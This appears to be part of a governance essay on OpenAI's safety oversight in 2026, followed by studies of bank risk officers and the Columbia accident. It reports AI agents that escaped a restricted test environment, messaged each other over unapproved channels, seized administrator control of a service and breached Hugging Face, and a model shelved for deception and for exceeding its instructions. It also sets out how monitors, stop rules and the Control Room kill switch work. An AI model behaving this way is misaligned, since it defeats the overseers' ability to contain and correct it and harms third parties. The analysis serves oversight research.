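OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether the company releases models such as Astra, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The report fairly describes the committee's power to halt a release, but it does not establish that the committee voted on Astra. No public record of such a vote has appeared.

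The committee was probably involved, since management is supposed to brief it before major releases and Astra was the company's first Critical model. In July a spokesperson told Nolan that the committee was overseeing the review of the security incident, so its members were already following the subject closely. But if the committee was only briefed and did not object, it never approved the release, and management alone decided that the safeguards were good enough.

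When TechCrunch published its report, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer the reporter's question about his views. Paul Christiano, the committee's most experienced alignment researcher, cannot have taken part as a member because the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment six days after the release.

It is unclear whether the committee, the strongest independent check on OpenAI's management, examined Astra thoroughly or only briefly. The company could easily publish one sentence saying whether the committee approved a Critical model and whether the vote was unanimous.

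### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company confirmed on September 28 that the release would not go ahead, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. The model's greater persistence at finishing tasks was useful but came with more unauthorised behaviour.

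The Associated Press attributed the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Winnipeg Free Press). "Researchers" could easily mean both people who worked on training the model and Jain's safety staff. If the concerns came from the people who trained it, this would support the main argument for the merger, that people close to a model notice more of its faults. If they came from the safety staff, it would be better evidence that reviewers under the chief research officer can still be heard.

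Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, which suggests that her team's findings were central, but a head of safety would be the natural person to explain it even if Chen or Altman had decided.

The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the Astra decision that the merged team has some authority. OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards for Astra once the model might be Critical, and the company had just announced that it might be. No equally public commitment required OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. However, after the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to block a release, so the case also suggests that the company kept that promise at least once.

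Cancelling the release delayed OpenAI by several weeks, not by a generation of models. Four weeks later it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a related model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The GPT-6.2 card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI was evidently still testing for deception. Seven weeks is a substantial delay for a company that competes month by month, but a reviewer would find it much harder to get a model stopped for a year.

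### How much the two decisions prove

The table sets out the decisions in order. "Not public" means that no reliable account identifies the person or the recommendation.

| Decision | What reviewers found | Who recommended | Who decided | Outcome | Position of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | No review beforehand | Nobody | Microsoft | Test went ahead | Joint board of two companies |
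| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safe enough, after rushed tests | Not public | OpenAI management | Released on time | Separate preparedness team |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not public at launch | Not public | Not public | Released before its safety report | Not public |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought it felt off | Not public | OpenAI management | Released, then withdrawn | Before the merger |
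| Open-weight model, July 2025 | More tests needed | Not public | Not public; Altman announced it | Delayed, then released | Before the merger |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Not public | Not public | Released; critics disputed the safeguards | Apparently under Altman |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could exploit serious flaws in major software | Not public | Anthropic management | Restricted release | Responsible Scaling Officer and internal teams |
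| Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Not public | Not public | Delayed, then released with limits | Under the chief research officer |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception; exceeded its instructions | Not public; researchers raised concerns | Not public | Not released | Under the chief research officer |

On its own, this table could suggest that OpenAI's reviewers became more powerful after the merger. The company launched GPT-4o twice despite rushed tests or doubts when safety was more separate, but after the merger it held back both models that ran into trouble. Those two cases at least refute the claim that a safety team under a chief research officer can never stop or delay a launch.

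But much else changed at the same time. Two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in July, and critics immediately asked whether they had crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode put that question to OpenAI through Nolan two weeks before the company applied the threshold to Astra. OpenAI would have found it very awkward to rate its next, stronger model only High and release it on schedule.

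A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July, and in August the European Union gained the power to inspect models and restrict their sale, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its wider slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down. That threat probably came too late to explain the first Astra warning on August 7, although it may have influenced what followed. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

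The planned share listing gave OpenAI good reason to avoid a second scandal, because investors dislike lawsuits and sudden regulation. But investors also like revenue, and delaying models reduces it, so the listing also gave the company a reason not to hold them back.

An invented example shows how much these pressures matter. Suppose someone thinks the merged team is equally likely to have real authority or none. If it has authority, there is an 80% chance that two models are held back in such a summer. If a team without authority had only a 10% chance of the same result, as in a quiet year, the two decisions would raise the estimate that the team has authority from 50% to 89%. If outside pressure made that result 50% likely even for a team without authority, the estimate would rise only to 62%.

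Pressure alone does not easily explain Anthropic's position in August, when it insisted that its safeguards were good enough and that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing a share listing, faced the same politicians as OpenAI, and had its own embarrassing results. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

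Outside pressure alone was therefore not enough to make a leading company hold back, so something at OpenAI must have differed. The difference could have been the authority of its safety staff. But a company with more to fix will stop more often, whoever its reviewers report to, and OpenAI's models had done more damage and its safeguards may have been worse than Anthropic's.

Deception and unauthorised actions make a model worse for customers as well as more dangerous. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy up a database does not want the agent to delete records and lie about it. Chen could therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra purely to protect the product. A research executive and a safety reviewer will often agree in cases like this, so these cases provide little evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

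The flattering GPT-4o update was the opposite kind of case because users liked the fault. No similar case has come to light since the merger. The most useful evidence would come from a model that is popular in early tests and has no obvious product defects but still worries the safety team, ideally at a time when there are no hearings or break-ins. If OpenAI held back such a model, the case for the merger would be much stronger.

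According to eWeek, Glaese said in August, "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development," and added that they vary with the level of risk. This is a good sign, because a manager who has publicly announced requirements will find it embarrassing to waive them. It would be more reassuring if the requirements also specified who may grant an exception.

### Overrides and delays that nobody hears about

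Most decisions are missing from the public record because companies rarely announce that management rejected a reviewer's advice, and the reviewer is usually bound by a confidentiality agreement and risks losing their job by speaking out. The Indian test became public about a year and a half after it happened, through someone who had left OpenAI. The complaints about the rushed GPT-4o tests took two months to emerge. The doubts about the flattering update emerged within about a week, but only because millions of people had noticed the fault themselves.

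By early December 2026, the merged organisation was only about five months old. If managers had overruled its reviewers in August over something users could not see, it would be normal for nobody outside to know yet, so the lack of such a report is weak evidence that it did not happen. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made that evidence weaker still, if their former colleagues are as afraid to speak as Korbak, Wang and Balesni say.

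The public record also leaves out unannounced delays, and counting them would make the reviewers look stronger. Kolter's committee, the most independent of OpenAI's reviewers, formally requested two delays. Its proceedings are confidential, as Fortune (2025) reported, and outsiders know about these requests only because Kolter testified about them in May 2026.

Nobody knows whether more delays or more overrides go unreported. A company has some reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible, as Altman did with the open-weight model, and hardly any reason to publicise an override. This suggests that the known cases make OpenAI look slightly better than the full record would. But a company also has reasons to hide a delay, which can alarm investors and help competitors plan. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper had found out.

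## Authority over research: the 2026 security incident at OpenAI

Less is publicly known about research decisions than about release decisions, but one failure in July 2026 was serious enough that OpenAI published a 37-page account of it. During internal cybersecurity tests, models left their restricted environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. A reviewer would have had to stop a test to prevent the breach, because there was no launch to delay.

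### Missed chances to stop the tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved channel to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw agents reach the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents there were passing messages too. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

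That advice looks bad now, but it was understandable. The test measured how well models could hack, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the responders were expecting suspicious activity when they found it. As far as outsiders know, no executive was pressing them to continue, and stopping one test for a few days would have caused little disruption. People can make the wrong decision about a dangerous model even without the conflict of interest that worries critics of OpenAI's July merger.

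Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents brought down a shared internal service. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and made repairs. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message channel or understand what the agents' communication meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, and they did most of the damage at Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

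Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Another alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, led OpenAI to the source of the breach. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and on July 20 they found evidence linking OpenAI's own models to the breach.

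| Date | What staff knew | What happened next | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen forbidden messages and internet access | The agents' activity continued | Not public |
| June 27 | Responders had traced an alert to a test and found the messages | Staff on call advised that no stop was necessary | Not public |
| July 5–7 | Responders had found that agents controlled a shared service | Staff repaired the service, and tests resumed | Not public |
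| July 19 | A new alert pointed to the same kind of test | Responders began stopping the tests within hours | Incident responders |

The responders in June seem to have lacked a rule for when to stop a test, and enough information to see that this one should be stopped. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked the power to stop it. They took a whole service offline in July without any reported resistance.

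The restart on July 7 may have been the worst of these decisions. The tests had already stopped, so extra caution would only have meant waiting longer. If someone outside the testing team had had to approve the restart and had asked what else the company knew about these agents, they might have found the record of the June 27 alert, which was already eight days old when the July investigation began. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or whether it required approval.

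### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and could have caught much of this. They covered many of the company's largest training runs and most employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

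The estimate may well be right, though OpenAI made it after studying this behaviour closely. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the test continued after responders received one on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its best models and on major training runs because it considered these the riskiest work. That was a reasonable guess, but it meant that tests in which models had powerful tools and fewer safeguards went unmonitored. Leaving them unmonitored broke no published rule, because OpenAI's frameworks mostly concern releases.

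During its training in May and June, the prototype picked up some of the habits it later showed in the tests. OpenAI monitored "many" of its major training runs, but has not said whether this was one of them. If it was, either the monitors missed the behaviour or someone saw the warnings and did not act. If it wasn't, the gap in monitoring included this training run as well as the tests.

### How far to trust the account

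Nearly all the findings about who knew what come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI models under control, wrote a separate 91-page report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to staff but, according to Forlini, asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. They could explain in detail what the models did in that period. They could not explain why people had let the models continue, because the period excluded the warning in May, the decision on June 27, the repairs on July 5 and the response on July 19.

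CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the investigation and the repairs. It did not publish either body's conclusions or describe either as taking part in the decisions of June 27 or July 7.

OpenAI admitted fault in both of its August 26 publications, though more frankly in the blog post than in the technical report. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". In both, it left many organisational questions to a further review of how staff had handled the warnings.

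State attorneys general may obtain better evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Messages from June 27 would show whether anyone argued for stopping the test and who responded.

### The pause in training

After July 19, OpenAI went beyond stopping the tests and paused its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype and closely related models. On July 25, the company stopped training the prototype altogether. On July 29, it shut down another version it had since found, which suggests that nobody had a complete list of where the models were running.

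OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. The pause was expensive, but it was only partial because the smaller runs continued.

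The company said it slowed down because of the incident and because of evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this evidence also triggered the Preparedness Framework's limits on developing such a model. A written rule therefore appears to have held back research as well as a release, which is encouraging for people who want stronger rules.

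It is hard to say how much the rule mattered on its own. On August 18, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it listed the delay to its major training runs among its responses to the incident. The rule and the incident probably both contributed to the delay. Without the July breach, the same finding about Astra might have led to a shorter or narrower pause.

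It is not publicly known who ordered the pause. OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and list the company as author. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but that does not establish that he gave the order.

During the pause, OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment work. Moving researchers on that scale would normally need the agreement of Mark Chen, the chief research officer, or of someone above him. If Chen did agree, this counts in favour of giving one executive both jobs, because he could halt a run and reassign its staff on the same day. But the head of research would then have accepted the pause, and there is still no public example of a safety reviewer pausing a major training run against the wishes of the research side.

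### New rules on stopping and restarting

A rule that resulted from this summer's incident requires responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to alert them within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, so an agent could still operate for about an hour after detection before being paused.

The responders on June 27 thought the alert was real but did not justify a stop. The August rule makes no exception for a real alert that seems harmless, so they would have had to pause the test if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. Responders still use their own judgement for lesser alerts, as they did in June. OpenAI was therefore also writing a severity scale, to cover such things as agents coordinating without permission and attempts to get around restrictions. Where the company draws the lines on that scale may matter more than the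 30 minutes.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The technical report lists the decisions these rules must cover, including isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and restoring service, but does not specify who will make those decisions. The promise suggests that the existing rules were unclear, so staff in June may not have known who had the authority to decide.

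The August rules were soon tested. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the agent had failed. At least some of the delay was therefore probably an engineering problem, which neither a different reporting line nor a reviewer with full authority to stop the run would have solved.

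OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, which include vetoes over training runs, eight days after this second escape. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger defences for resuming frontier training. OpenAI had its own strongest models attack the new environment, and they still found weaknesses. The power to stop a run therefore remains important, because the company cannot assume that its defences will hold.

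### The November measures

By November the company had built a better way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every task running a model in the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop. The system should also make it harder to overlook a running model, as OpenAI did until July 29.

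The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. On July 19, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert, and staff probably spent most of that time working out what the alert meant, so a faster switch would have saved little of it. A faster switch would not have helped on June 27 either, because nobody decided to use the one they had.

OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This measure goes further because a junior employee does not have to persuade a research executive to stop the work. OpenAI also now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Together, these measures would have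 covered the warning in May and the tests in July.

Automatic stops raise a separate question about who has the authority to grant exemptions. They will sometimes halt harmless work, and a researcher who loses several days to a false alarm will ask for an exemption. If the research side grants its own, the coverage could shrink again without anyone announcing it.

### Whether separate or combined teams would have done better

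The case for combining teams rests on a failure to share information. One team saw the warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know what it had seen. People who share a manager and a weekly meeting are more likely to hear about such signs.

But the information also failed to reach some people within the response effort. Responders found the agents' messages on June 27, and eight days later the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about them. A searchable record of past alerts that someone had to read before restarting a test might have helped more than changing the reporting lines.

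The July merger also joined the wrong teams for this purpose. It brought safety staff closer to researchers, but the security team repaired the service that month, and according to a second-hand account that team reports to Greg Brockman, outside research. OpenAI's remedy was a common procedure that brings in alignment, safety, security and training specialists when a model misbehaves. This supports the argument that teams can share information without reporting to the same executive.

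The gap in monitoring is a better argument for an independent check. The company had decided for itself which work was risky enough to monitor, and it missed a dangerous category. An internal auditor could have noticed this without understanding the models, by comparing a list of everything the models were doing with a list of what the monitors covered and asking about the difference. A research manager could do the same but has less reason to, since monitoring uses computing power that the research teams want.

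An outside auditor might also have missed the problem. OpenAI had tested the restricted environment and believed it was sound, and an auditor reading the results in June could easily have agreed. An auditor who followed the company's frameworks would also have spent most of their time on models heading for release.

Similar failures at other companies are a reason not to overstate the role of reporting lines in the incident. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. On paper, Anthropic had given its Responsible Scaling Officer a say over training as well as releases, but that did not prevent a similar failure, perhaps because none of these companies yet understood what their models would do in such a test.

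The merger deserves neither credit nor blame. The warnings in May and June came before it, and the restart on July 7 came too close to it for the new structure to have made much difference. The improvements since then don't show that the merger helped, because a company whose models had just broken into another company would have tightened its rules under almost any structure.

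## Statistical studies of risk officers in banks

OpenAI's breach of July 2026 was a single event, so there is no way to test whether a different organisational structure would have changed the outcome. Banks allow a better comparison because there are hundreds of them, they organise their risk staff in different ways, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them all at about the same time. Researchers have used these differences to test whether strong risk officers make banks safer, with conflicting results.

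### What a chief risk officer does

Each part of a bank may take a reasonable amount of risk while the bank as a whole takes far too much. Before the crisis, senior managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages on their own books, but not that their firms were also exposed to such mortgages through off-balance-sheet vehicles and complex securities. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes a description of this failure by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. A chief risk officer should add up such exposures across the whole bank and get them reduced if the total is too large.

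Before the financial crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer. Their head of risk usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy, according to Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. In the United States, rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, as Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

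A chief executive can order a trading desk to sell a position the same afternoon, which a committee that meets once a quarter cannot do. But a chief executive who wants growth may not want to hear that the bank is growing too fast, so the officer needs to tell the committee as well.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi and colleagues come closest to testing the reporting line itself. They collected 2006 governance data on 372 American banks and measured each bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008. For 85 of the larger banks, they could also find out whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive.

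Shares in these 85 banks lost an average of 26% over the 18 months. After adjusting for size, capital, type of business and other governance features, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Profits followed the same pattern.

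A gap of 52 points is suspiciously large for a difference in reporting lines. Only seven of the officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of it. The result held when Aebi and colleagues extended the period to March 2009, adjusted returns for common stock market factors, and controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis. These checks are useful, but they all rely on the same 13 banks at most. In a separate check, they added further governance data from commercial databases, which left them with 24 explanatory variables, far too many for a sample of 54 banks.

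The result for banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive is also odd. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives care more about growth and neglect the officer's warnings. That would explain why the officer did not help, but not why these banks did worse than the others, many of which had no chief risk officer on their executive board. Perhaps banks that planned to take more risk were also more likely to appoint a chief risk officer.

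Banks did no better simply for having a chief risk officer on the executive board or for having a risk committee, although banks whose committees met more often had better returns. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before a bank did better than it would have with no committee, and the average committee met four times.

Afanasyeva, Lapina and Scherbina's later study, *Risk Management, Corporate Governance and Investment Banking*, also looked at whom the chief risk officer reports to. Its sample of 29 investment banks in 2011, 14 of them in Eastern Europe, is too small and mixed to be conclusive.

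### An index of strong risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and followed them from 1995 to 2010. They built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
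- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical fall was 4.7%. If a bank's risk management index was one standard deviation higher, an ordinary difference between two banks, its average fall was about 5% smaller the next year. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the same difference in the index went with a 13% smaller fall, which would bring the typical fall down to 4.1%. Banks that had scored high on the index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis years.

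This effect is much more believable than one of 52 points, and it rests on far more data. However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and choose strong risk officers. In an invented example, 40 cautious banks lose 10% in a crisis, 40 bold banks lose 30%, and risk officers have no effect. If 30 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, the banks with strong officers lose 15% on average and the others lose 25%. A researcher who could not observe caution would wrongly attribute the ten-point difference to the officers.

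Ellul and Yerramilli take this problem seriously, and some of their own evidence suggests it is real. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it any more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to change little over time, and it could well explain both the weak risk officers and the losses.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of constant caution, but a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may sell its risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The result held. It also held when they allowed for the bank's own past risk, and when they added ten investment banks, including Lehman Brothers.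 But banks of similar size tend to have similar businesses and supervisors, so the prediction may still reflect something besides risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

Strong risk management at first seemed to go with smaller holdings of the riskier mortgage securities, but this link largely disappeared once the analysis fully accounted for the bank's size. This weakens the case that good risk officers helped, because avoiding those securities is the most obvious way they could have done so.

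The index leaves out the reporting line, so it can't be used to check what Aebi and colleagues found. But Ellul and Yerramilli tested the officer's relative pay, as a sign of power, separately from the quality of the board committee. During the crisis, smaller share-price falls and a lower share of bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated with higher relative pay for the officer. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, neither measure had a clear effect on its own.

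### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines the use of new and complex derivatives at 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on other assets or events. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of these new and complex derivatives.

Pernell and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that the new officers saw their job as getting the highest return for the risk the bank was allowed to take, not as keeping risk low. They regarded a wide safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that derivatives helped them bring risk right up to the limit. An earlier version of the paper, Dobbin's *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), adds that risk experts were also trying to secure their own place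 in a company run for its shareholders.

The second reason is what Pernell and colleagues call "organizational licensing". Once a bank has a risk officer, managers on the trading desks feel less need to police themselves. Pernell's university, the University of Toronto, compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac fire warden. That comparison seems unfair, because licensing can happen even if the risk officer is excellent.

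Derivatives are an imperfect measure of risk, since banks also use them to protect against losses. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a chief risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management is consistent with this.

### Banks that had no choice

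Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to tell whether the officers themselves reduce risk. The Dodd-Frank Act partly solves this problem because it forced large banks to appoint such officers. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied when the law passed. Risk at the fourteen banks that had to set up a proper risk committee did not fall more than at the other banks.

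Only four banks in the study had to appoint a chief risk officer. Their shares ended up about 23% more volatile than the comparison would predict, but this effect disappeared when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. They also found no significant change in the use of derivatives after the forced appointments. This weakens the case of Pernell and colleagues, but only a little, because the sample is so small.

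The final version of the study adds data up to 2018. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed lower risk after the change, 14% showed higher risk and 83% showed no significant difference, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Chance would produce roughly the same 3%. The 14% is more than chance would produce, but it is weak evidence that the officers increased risk because the tests overlap heavily.

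In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, René Stulz, James Tompkins and colleagues found that banks did not become less risky when the law forced them to adopt a risk committee. Those that had already chosen to have one had lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew a lot about risk. In interviews, the researchers found that the committees monitor management and don't just approve its proposals, but that tasks required by regulators take up much of the committees' attention.

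These studies could have missed a benefit, though, because most of the years after the forced changes were calm, and a risk officer is useful mainly in a crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management had higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in ordinary years.

### Titles and power

| Study | What distinguished the banks | Who chose it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
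| Aebi and colleagues | Officer reported to the board | The bank | Smaller losses in the crisis |
| Aebi and colleagues | Officer reported to the chief executive | The bank | Larger losses in the crisis |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Senior, well-paid officer and active committee | The bank | Smaller falls on the worst days |
| Pernell and colleagues | Appointment of an officer | The bank, under pressure from regulators | More complex derivatives |
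| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Officer or committee required by law | The law | No clear change in risk |

The most natural explanation for these mixed results is that a risk officer's title has little effect and that the officer's power matters more. The studies with favourable results measured pay, access to the board or an active committee, while the others mostly measured whether the post existed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive with "risk" in their title and could not tell whom that person reported to. They suggest that some banks may have filled the post without giving its holder any power.

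All the favourable results in the table come from banks that chose their own arrangements, so the banks' caution could explain both the arrangements and the results. Nobody has randomly assigned powerful risk officers to some banks and not others, and the law could require only the post and the reporting line, not the officer's power.

Power also helps only if the officer uses it for safety. If Pernell and colleagues are right about what chief risk officers wanted, a more powerful officer would have pushed the bank even closer to its limits. The same goes for boards. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and sometimes did worse, perhaps because those directors had pressed for higher profits beforehand.

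### From banks to AI companies

The bank studies give little support for returning OpenAI's safety team to the chief executive, as critics of the July merger might want, because the good results in Aebi and colleagues' sample were associated with risk officers who reported to the board. None of the studies isolates an arrangement like OpenAI's, which resembles a chief risk officer reporting to the head of trading. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that this would be worse than reporting to the chief executive. Few AI companies have an executive risk officer of any kind to compare.

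A bank loses its own money when it makes a bad loan. The loss appears in its accounts within a year or two and the share price falls, so the bank's owners have some reason to want a good risk officer. If someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company that built the model. AI companies therefore have less reason to give a risk officer real power voluntarily, and a researcher who looked only at their share prices could miss the harm altogether.

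A bank's risk officer can also point to earlier failures, such as those of 1998 and 2008, and show what a similar loss would do to the bank today. A safety reviewer at an AI company often has to argue that a model might do something no model has done before. The lack of precedent makes the reviewer easier to dismiss, so independence may matter more than it does in a bank. But it also makes close knowledge of the model more important, which is a reason to keep reviewers near research. The bank studies cannot show which effect is larger.

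Outside supervision is another difference between banks and AI companies. Bank supervisors can demand changes before anything goes wrong, and a risk officer who loses an argument can point out that the Federal Reserve will ask about it. Regulators of AI companies acquired their powers only recently and have hardly used them. A post that works in a bank partly because of this outside pressure might achieve less in an AI company with the same organisation chart.

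OpenAI's arrangement is better than a bank's in one respect, because its Safety and Security Committee must ignore shareholders' financial interests when it decides on safety, while bank directors were free to push for profit. If bank boards failed in 2008 because they put profit ahead of limiting risk, having the head of safety report directly to this committee could be more effective than having a risk officer report directly to a bank's board.

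The licensing effect seems the most likely to carry over to AI companies, because it requires only that people relax when someone else is responsible. An engineer who knows that a safety team will examine the model next week may look less carefully at a strange result today. This could happen whether the safety team is inside or outside research. A company could check for it by comparing how many problems the training teams report themselves before and after a reorganisation.

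There will be no statistical studies like these of AI companies for a long time. Only about a dozen companies have published detailed safety frameworks, and they choose their own arrangements, as banks do, so the cautious ones may choose differently from the rest. If Anthropic had fewer accidents than xAI over the next five years, nobody could tell from that whether its Responsible Scaling Officer had prevented some or the company was more careful to begin with.

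## Accident investigations in spaceflight and aircraft certification

Accident investigators study a single disaster by reading the e-mails and questioning the people who were there, so they can learn why it happened, which counting accidents at different companies cannot show. Investigators of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes found that the people whose job was to warn of danger depended on the people who wanted to go ahead.

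### The loss of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. Managers of the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so the programme paid the people who checked it. The programme's manager was responsible for safety as well as cost and schedule, and had only one person on his safety staff.

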